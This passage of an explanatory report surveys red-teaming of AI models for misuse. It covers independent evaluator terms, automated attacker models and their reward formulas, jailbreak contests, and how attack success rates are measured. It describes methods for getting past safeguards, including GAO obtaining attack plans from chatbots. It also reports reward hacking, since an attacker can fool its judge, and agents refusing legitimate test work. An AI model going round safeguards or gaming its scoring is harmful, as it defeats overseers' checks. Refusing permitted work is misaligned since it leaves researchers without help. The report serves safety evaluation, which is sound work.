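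Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture appears to conflict with that standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and that Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better, but says that neither source exists yet.

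Red-teamers can also face legal risk because they deliberately do things that a company's terms of use forbid. In computer security, many companies publish a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. OpenAI's published contract excerpts cover confidentiality and publication but contain no such promise. Contracted testers at least have permission to attack the model. A researcher who probes the released product without a contract could lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter, and may decide that reporting a jailbreak isn't worth the trouble.

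The right to publish matters most when the results embarrass the company. Under OpenAI's published excerpts, testers need written approval before they publish work based on models that the public can't use. This restriction may matter less for an ordinary pre-release version once it launches, but the public never gets the helpful-only versions, so testers still need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned from them about a model's most dangerous skills. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most people will have moved on to a newer model.

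Several outside assessors have published their work after OpenAI reviewed it, including reports on GPT-5 by Irregular and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Another clause, which makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, is harder to defend because a tester bound by it couldn't freely tell readers which restrictions applied to the report.

### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside assessors into their offices. Apollo Research had argued for this approach in September. One of its reasons was that many risks depend on how a company controls and supervises its models as well as on the models. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on November 16.

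| Assessor | Subject | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitoring planned | METR publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
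| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's six staff at Anthropic have the widest access. They get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic said it would limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

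The first big test of these terms was discouraging. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than the categories in the October announcement.

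Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic block it entirely or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but the researchers had seen far fewer secrets because they based their review on a single internal report. Deeper access gives assessors better evidence, but it also shows them more that the company wants to hide. Readers then have to take more of the argument on trust, although they have better reason to trust the assessors.

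OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, described its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests and many records of past training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. If Transluce and OpenAI's executives can't settle a dispute over redactions, Transluce can take it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the full report.

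Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. According to the details quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee's warning about a neglected safeguard could therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

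OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, and the company can ask assessors to delay publication. Delays are easier to justify for misuse than for most other subjects, because publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. But they should have a deadline, because a report published three months after a launch can't influence the decision to launch.

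OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

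### How much of this covers misuse

The arrangements at OpenAI hardly cover misuse by outsiders. OpenAI describes the initial focus as alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". Apollo, METR and Transluce mostly look for models that deceive people or escape control, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. None of the four has the task of testing whether the released product could help a criminal with ransomware.

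METR's remit at Anthropic is broad enough to include misuse, but its November assessment was about research speed. Accenture's work is closer to misuse testing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming and tests of safeguards among the tasks for Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' knowledge of virology. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

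This is a missed opportunity, because only an insider can answer some of the hardest questions about misuse. An assessor with access to a company's systems could find out, for example, how quickly staff respond when monitoring flags an account, or whether they respond at all. Ordinary red-teamers can send a malicious request, but they can't see what happens inside the company afterward.

### The costs to testers, and who can judge the answers

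Red-teamers have to think like attackers and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive, with members of marginalised groups at particular risk. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They don't estimate how common the harm is, so a company can't tell from their paper how much support its testers will need. Automated testing can reduce how much people have to read, but someone still has to look at the worst cases.

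Testers also have to protect dangerous material. Criminals could use a new jailbreak until the developer fixed it, or a helpful-only model for as long as it worked. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Small organisations can struggle to afford such spending, and developers have good reason to be careful about whom they trust with unprotected models.

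The shortage of qualified testers may be the hardest limit to overcome. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that testers would need more and more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is, and more effort to get a dangerous answer. In cybersecurity, a team can avoid some of the need for expert judgement by testing the model's code on a practice network. Biology depends much more on that judgement, because nobody can responsibly make a pathogen just to check the instructions.

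## How the search is carried out

Testers can search for ways to misuse a model by hand, with programs that write attacks, or both. They also use public contests and catalogues of attacks that worked before. Companies now release models so often that hand-testing alone can't keep up, according to *AutoRISE* (2026), which presents an automated tool.

### Testing by hand

A manual test starts with a hypothesis about where the safeguards are weak. An expert might suspect, for example, that a classifier detects a malicious request at the start of a conversation but misses it late in a long coding session. The expert tries the request at both points, reads the answers closely, and uses them to choose the next attempt. A polite refusal suggests that the model itself declined the request, while an answer that stops halfway suggests that a classifier blocked the rest.

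When an attempt works, the expert repeats it to rule out luck and changes one thing at a time to find out why it worked. The expert then writes up the tests. The write-up should include failed attempts so that the next tester doesn't waste time repeating them.

People who test by hand also use tools. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) observed professionals trying to break into a real network. The best ran automated scans and then carefully checked the results themselves, while the weaker ones trusted the scans and missed flaws.

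### Using one model to attack another

In automated testing, a program runs the same cycle of trying, reading and adapting. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a version from Microsoft that uses three models:

1. The attacker model receives a harmful goal and a general strategy, and writes a message to the target model.
2. The target answers. In the longer version of the test, the attacker reads the answer and tries again, for up to five turns.
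3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the harmful goal. The conversation ends early if a score passes 0.9.
4. The program runs several attempts at the same goal, then adjusts the attacker to write more messages like those that scored above average.

The size of the adjustment depends on how unusual a score is within its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

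Suppose four attempts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the last attempt gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others get −0.6 each. Training pushes the attacker strongly toward whatever it did in the last attempt. If all four score the same, the attacker learns nothing from them. The judge has to be reliable, because an attacker can also raise its score by fooling it.

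Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before training, it got harmful answers for about 60 percent of the goals on two standard lists. After training, it succeeded on 90 percent of one list and 91 percent of the other. Against three models it hadn't trained on, it succeeded on 82 to 93 percent. Removing a model's refusals was not enough to make it a good attacker, as the uncensored models the researchers tried succeeded on at most 55 percent of the goals.

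Other methods don't train the attacker. In *AutoRISE*, an AI agent writes and improves the code for attack strategies, each of which can produce many prompts. The tool needs only ordinary paid access to the models.

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, learns by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it is too effective an attacker to release.

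An attacker model must also comply with requests to write attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a tool whose AI agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because it misidentified the tester as a criminal. Models with strong safety training also refused to write attacks on chemical, biological and nuclear topics, so the researchers used Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, as both attacker and judge. A developer can avoid these refusals by using a helpful-only version of its own model, but outside testers need the developer's permission to use one. Refusals therefore cause the most trouble for independent tests of the most dangerous topics.

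### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

An automated attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to look for a second trick once it has found one that works. It may produce 10,000 successful attacks that all exploit the same weakness, and a developer who fixes that weakness will still know little about any others. In 2024, OpenAI noted that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work.

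Beutel, Xiao and colleagues measured this trade-off at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). They used small attacker models to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. To measure the attacks' diversity, they converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how far apart the lists were. A diversity of 0 means the attacks are practically identical.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
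|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches of attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given a varied list of goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Same list, and rewarded for differing from its own past attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same list, and rewarded for differing from them in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

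The last three rows are OpenAI's own method, which has two stages. First, a language model turns a collection of human-written attacks into thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success. Then the attacker trains on those goals. In the last two rows, it makes five attempts in a row at each goal and can see what it has already tried. Its reward is a product:

reward = success × similarity to the example × novelty × brevity

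Novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the program multiplies the factors, a near-copy of an earlier attack scores close to zero, however well it works. Similarity to the example counts only for the first attempt, and novelty only for later ones. The researchers added brevity as a factor because attackers could otherwise seem original by padding their messages with irrelevant text. For the style version, they removed the part of each attack's numbers that reflected its topic, so that using one trick for two different crimes counts as repetition.

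These success rates overstate how well the attackers did, because they come from a general filter for harmful content. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the answers met the specific goals, success fell to 15 percent for the attacker with only the varied list and 3 percent for the two with novelty rewards. The attackers had mostly written whatever set off the filter rather than pursuing their assigned goals. A company testing whether its model will help with ransomware learns little from an attacker that gets the model to write violent threats.

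Microsoft's work in 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings as training went on. They tried two published remedies that encourage varied wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. This makes sense, because an attacker can change its words and still tell the same kind of story. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, which is close to what OpenAI's style reward was meant to do.

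*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked this narrowing across three training runs. The share of goals achieved on the attacker's first attempt rose from 4 percent or less to between 58 and 85 percent, while the variety of attacks on each goal fell by 37 to 39 percent. Fictional and hypothetical framings made up 14 percent of successful attacks early in training and 63 percent at the end. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so an early check would have missed the later decline.

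The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because longer attacks tend to look more alike on this measure and the attacks grew longer during training. Among attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28 to 32 percent. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, and tested only single messages between two small models.

Researchers at NVIDIA tried to vary the attacker's instructions. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a large model write specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request, then combined them into more than 36,000 training prompts. Their best attacker's success rate rose from 34 to 85 percent on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 21 to 29 percent on new kinds of goal, which the researchers scored differently.

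Successful attacks were still slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Adding an explicit reward for variety improved both variety and success on new goals in some runs, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. A team that uses such a reward has to plan for failed runs, and should read the attacks as well as check the diversity score.

### Using human finds as seeds

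In a mixed method, people supply the ideas, and a program rewrites a known attack in many ways and tries each version on the target. The program keeps the versions that work or add something new, then varies those again.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how much each part of such a program contributes. They took seeds from vulnerability databases and research papers, covered six categories of failure, and gave the program 1,000 prompts to use against gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable model from OpenAI. The program found 47 confirmed weaknesses, while three human experts with the same number of queries found 12. The researchers then removed one part at a time.

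| Version of the program | Weaknesses found | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| Without collected seeds | 28 | 4 of 6 |
| Without the rule requiring variety | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| Without the rule requiring coverage | 44 | 2 of 6 |
| Without the limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 |

The version without the coverage rule found almost as many weaknesses as the complete one, but they were all in two categories. Removing the limit on prompts uncovered five more weaknesses, but the yield fell from 4.7 per hundred prompts to 1.1.

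The comparison with the experts is less useful for understanding misuse, because most of the six categories concern a model's own bad behaviour, such as deceiving people or deliberately underperforming, and three experts are a small sample. The evidence on seeds is more relevant, because it suggests that a program depends heavily on the ideas people give it.

### Public competitions

Contests bring in people with different habits and ideas, so they tend to produce varied attacks. Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes, according to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its November 2026 contest drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 of the participants broke a model's safeguards even once. In October, Gray Swan had relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes and a focus on AI agents, according to *AI security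 company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

In an earlier Gray Swan contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Prize money is therefore best spent on attacks against the most resistant models. The contest tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection against someone else's agent. The evidence applies only indirectly to misuse, where the attacker is the user.

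A badly chosen prize can narrow a contest, just as a badly chosen score narrows an automated search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a $20,000 contest that deducted points for long attacks and paid $200 for the shortest one that worked on each challenge. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation. But criminals don't care how long an attack is, so such rules could discourage contestants from trying realistic methods that take more words.

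### Replaying known attacks

Testers can also save successful attacks and run them on every new model. This takes little work and subjects every model to the same test. Gray Swan does this with new releases and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 human-written cyber prompts on six models in September 2026, and the two best models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of them.

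The attacks can come from any of the other methods. In *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues analysed a contest with 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. The organisers turned the results into a reusable set of 4,700 attack prompts, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

A good score on old attacks can be very misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared a fixed attack template with a search that adapted to each target. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with an added defence called MELON, the success rates were 0 percent for the template and 89 percent for the search. These were hijacking attacks, but the same could easily happen with misuse, because real attackers will also change their approach when the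 first one fails.

Attack catalogues go out of date as developers train models against known attacks. *AutoRISE* found that existing catalogues largely fail on frontier models. Replaying old attacks is still a good way to check that a weakness hasn't returned, but it can't find a new kind of attack.

### When the model is an agent

An agent can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Criminals already use models this way. Oathout and colleagues report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, a campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

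Testers of an AI agent have to judge what it built as well as what it told the user. They give the agent a task in a sealed test environment, let it work, and keep everything it leaves behind, including its files, the commands it ran and its changes to the system. Security experts then work out whether what the agent built is dangerous, if necessary by running it in isolation.

Testers who read only the conversation can misjudge what an agent has produced. The agent may fill its replies with warnings and still leave a working attack tool in the folder, or it may say it has finished a tool that doesn't run.

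With agents too, testers need to measure skill as well as willingness. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that Dziemian presented as a joint project of Gray Swan and UK AISI, has harmful and harmless tasks in 11 categories. It records whether the agent refuses and how accurately it uses its tools. If an agent can't do the harmless version of a task, its failure on the harmful version probably comes from a lack of skill rather than unwillingness.

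Building the practice environments takes much more work than writing a prompt. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) automates this by having a model invent scenarios, turn them into concrete test cases and try them out. It then turns some of the cases into a fixed benchmark and runs it on seven agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with four models. The same model may have different tools and permissions in each program, so a safe result in one is weak evidence that the model is safe in another.

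### How the methods compare

| Method | Novelty | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert by hand | High with a good expert | High if the expert works like the attacker in the threat model | High | Low | Narrow |
| Automated search | Mostly combines known tricks | Varies | High to set up, low per attempt | Fair, but training runs differ | Many goals, often few tactics |
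| Human seeds with machine variants | Depends on the seeds | Fairly high if the seeds come from real attacks | Moderate | Fair | Wide if the program enforces coverage |
| Public competition | High | Real people, but they chase prizes | Prizes and organisation | Low | Wide but uneven |
| Replay | None | Falls as the attacks age | Very low | Very high | Limited to the catalogue |

The novelty rating for automated search is based partly on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which reports no completely new strategy among its program's successful attacks. Wei and colleagues counted 12 new attack patterns, but they measured novelty by distance from known examples, so an unusual version of an old trick could count as new. This rating is the one most likely to change as attacker models improve.

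### Do people still find what machines miss?

In 2025, the evidence mostly suggested that people were better than automated search at finding attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared its contestants with an automated search on 29 hijacking scenarios. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. However, this compared the combined results of up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

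*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that an AI agent called ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people had found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of them, it found each one at least once, so it had the technical skill but had failed to notice the signs. Of 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

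By November 2026, automated systems were better than people at getting past a known safeguard. That month Anthropic presented Anvil, an automated red-teamer that runs on its Claude models. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks in a bug bounty for Anthropic's biology classifiers. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

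Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and tied in the other. It also got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of cyber task and model, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In a third test, it needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. A year earlier, people had been the ones who needed fewer requests.

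The common claim that experts find jailbreaks that machines miss is out of date, at least when the tester already has a question and a safeguard to beat. Anvil's biology and cyber results don't show whether a machine would think of a harm that nobody had listed, as OpenAI's testers did when they noticed that GPT-4 could encode text, or whether it could tell instructions that would really help a virologist from ones that only sound right. A company with a tool like Anvil should probably have its experts spend less time hunting for jailbreaks and more time choosing the questions and judging the answers.

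## What counts as a finding, and how serious it is

Human and automated attacks on a model produce many alarming answers, but some are wrong and others contain nothing a search engine wouldn't provide. Testers therefore have to check an answer before they call it a finding, and then judge how much harm it could do. Companies and researchers apply different standards at both stages, so their results for the same model can appear to conflict.

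### From a disturbing answer to a finding

Suppose a tester playing one of the extortionists from the earlier example gets a model to write a program for breaking into a company's customer database.

The tester should start by repeating the attempt, because a prompt that works once may fail the next nine times. An attempt that keeps working is strong evidence that the model can produce the harmful output. Kaur (2026) gives a formula for the strength of this evidence in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test procedure raises a false alarm one time in 100, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 100.

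The tester then has to run the program against a practice database to find out whether it works. A program that crashes still shows that the safeguards failed, but it gives the extortionists little help. When Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues labelled models' answers for *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), they counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successful attacks even if the steps wouldn't work, but they counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The rule for weapons and hacking makes sense for a study of refusals, but anyone estimating the danger to the company also needs to know whether the program works.

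To count as a finding, an answer also has to break one of the developer's rules. Some users trick Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it, and call this a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes those instructions itself and doesn't count revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

The last check is the baseline, meaning what the extortionists could get without this model. The tester should give the same task to a weaker model and look for public tools that do the same job. If a free model writes an equally good program, the jailbreak has hardly helped them. The comparison should also account for time and skill, because a beginner may be unable to build a program that an expert could assemble from public sources in a month.

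### Attack plans from four chatbots

Covert government tests illustrate how hard these checks can be to apply. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two of them to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each platform produced a plan with a method and specific targets in less than 12 hours. GAO finished the report in October and released it on November 18.

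The plans clearly broke the platforms' rules. In every test, the platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

The evidence that the attack plans were accurate is fairly good. GAO checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts it could safely verify. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts commanded a fire department's bomb squad. Nobody could responsibly carry out a whole plan, so this evidence will always be weaker than evidence about a program that testers can run.

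GAO did less to establish how reliably the attacks work. ABC News reports that investigators ran the experiment once per platform and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan. Four successes out of four are unlikely to be luck, but readers can't tell which chatbot is safest or how often another attempt would succeed. GAO also withheld details to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but keeps outsiders from repeating the tests exactly.

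The most difficult part is setting the baseline, which is what an attacker could do without AI. According to the public summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the AI platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A rule that excluded these answers because the facts are available elsewhere would be too strict. Weeks of preparation give an attacker time to make mistakes, attract attention or give up, so removing them could matter a great deal. But GAO's summary of its methods mentions no group that planned the same attacks without AI, so the time saved is an estimate.

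The tests are convincing evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 failed against common techniques, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since then.

### Attack success rate

GAO reported four cases individually. Testers with thousands of results usually summarise them as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful.

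Kaur argues that the attack success rate depends on the model and also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers sample the model's answers. Changing any of the other factors can change the rate while the model stays the same. Companies often quote the rate as if it described the model alone.

**The number of tries.** The usual definition doesn't quite match common practice. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, researchers usually report the share of harmful goals achieved, and many count a goal as achieved if any one of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

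1 − (1 − p)^K

For a goal that the model helps with only once in 100 tries, this makes an enormous difference.

| Tries allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a real comparison, in which Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded 89 percent of the time, against 31 percent for a well-known rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang's attack had generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival had generated only one.

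They then tested simple persistence by repeatedly sending a smaller version of Llama 2 the plain text of 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no jailbreak and with the model set to answer more randomly than usual. Within 50 tries, it gave at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 percent and most scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new jailbreak should first check that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

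The right number of tries depends on the attacker in the threat model. One try is realistic for someone who asks a chatbot on impulse. Fifty tries are realistic for extortionists, unless the company bans their account after the tenth request.

**The choice of requests.** Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Models answered up to 94 percent of the requests in some categories without any jailbreak, but answering requests this mild is not a serious safety failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two.

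Researchers can't read tens of thousands of answers, so they usually use a program, called a judge, to determine which attacks succeeded. The simplest judges search for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and count any answer without one as a success. Others are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, or language models given written scoring instructions.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to find out how researchers define harm. Only five papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harmful.

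The researchers then ran eight automated judges on the same 2,080 answers, which they produced by using two attacks with 520 harmful requests on two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One attack adds a string of characters to the request, and the other alters the model to remove its tendency to refuse. One researcher labelled the 1,040 answers to the first attack by hand. The table compares those labels with the labels from two of the judges, OpenAI's moderation filter and a classifier from the research benchmark HarmBench.

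| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels show little difference in safety between the two models, but a paper that used only the HarmBench classifier could have called Llama 3 safer, and one that used only the moderation filter could have called it less safe. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation. The gap it showed between the models could be chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The moderation filter flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labeller had not counted as successful attacks, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or weapons.

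High overall agreement can hide disagreement about which attacks succeeded. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89 percent, but 918 of those were answers that none of them counted as a successful attack. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human labeller considered successful attacks.

Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as successes. One of the judges Wan and colleagues used scored answers from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6 percent when they counted scores of 3 or more and 1.3 percent when they counted only 5s.

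The study is limited by its older models and single set of English requests, and a different labeller might have disagreed with some of the human labels. Current language models would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as counting a refusal as a bomb recipe. But even better judges would still need the researchers to define what counts as harm. For example, when Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as a parody.

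### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. First, both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. Red-teamers break this condition when they compare an attack that had 392 chances to succeed with one that had a single chance, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Second, the measurements must be valid, so the requests have to be harmful and the judge has to recognise success.

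Using the same judge on both models isn't enough, because it may make different mistakes on each. The rate that a judge reports depends on its errors in both directions:

reported rate = (true rate × share of real successes it catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it counts as successes)

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look much easier to attack. Suppose attacks on both models succeed half the time. On model A, the judge catches 76 percent of the successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46 percent. On model B, it catches 90 percent and wrongly counts 30 percent, so the reported rate is 60 percent. The judge is right about 80 percent of the answers in both cases. Real judges can behave this way. One group of researchers found that two judges often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude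 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for well-defended models. If attacks succeed once in 1,000 attempts and the judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failures as successes, the reported success rate will be about 1.1 percent, and roughly ten out of eleven reported successes will be false. When the rate is this low, a person should therefore check every reported success. This takes much less work than reading all the answers, although it won't find successes that the judge missed.

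Some comparisons are still useful despite these warnings. Removing a model's tendency to refuse worked far better than adding characters to the request under all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A difference that large can hold up even with a poor judge, but one of two or three points often won't. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's instructions, version and cutoff, checking it against a small labelled sample, and reporting results under more than one judge. These steps take few resources compared with running the attacks.

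The warnings also don't apply when testers report findings without trying to turn them into a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can simply prove that a failure exists. GAO's four attack plans are useful as proof of this kind, but it would be a mistake to call them a 100 percent attack success rate.

### The safety margin and three grades of jailbreak

A success rate also gives every success the same weight. A jailbreak that gets an AI model to scan harmless code counts as much as one that gets it to write ransomware. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three grades by what they unblock.

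The mildest grade exists because of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic can widen or narrow this margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

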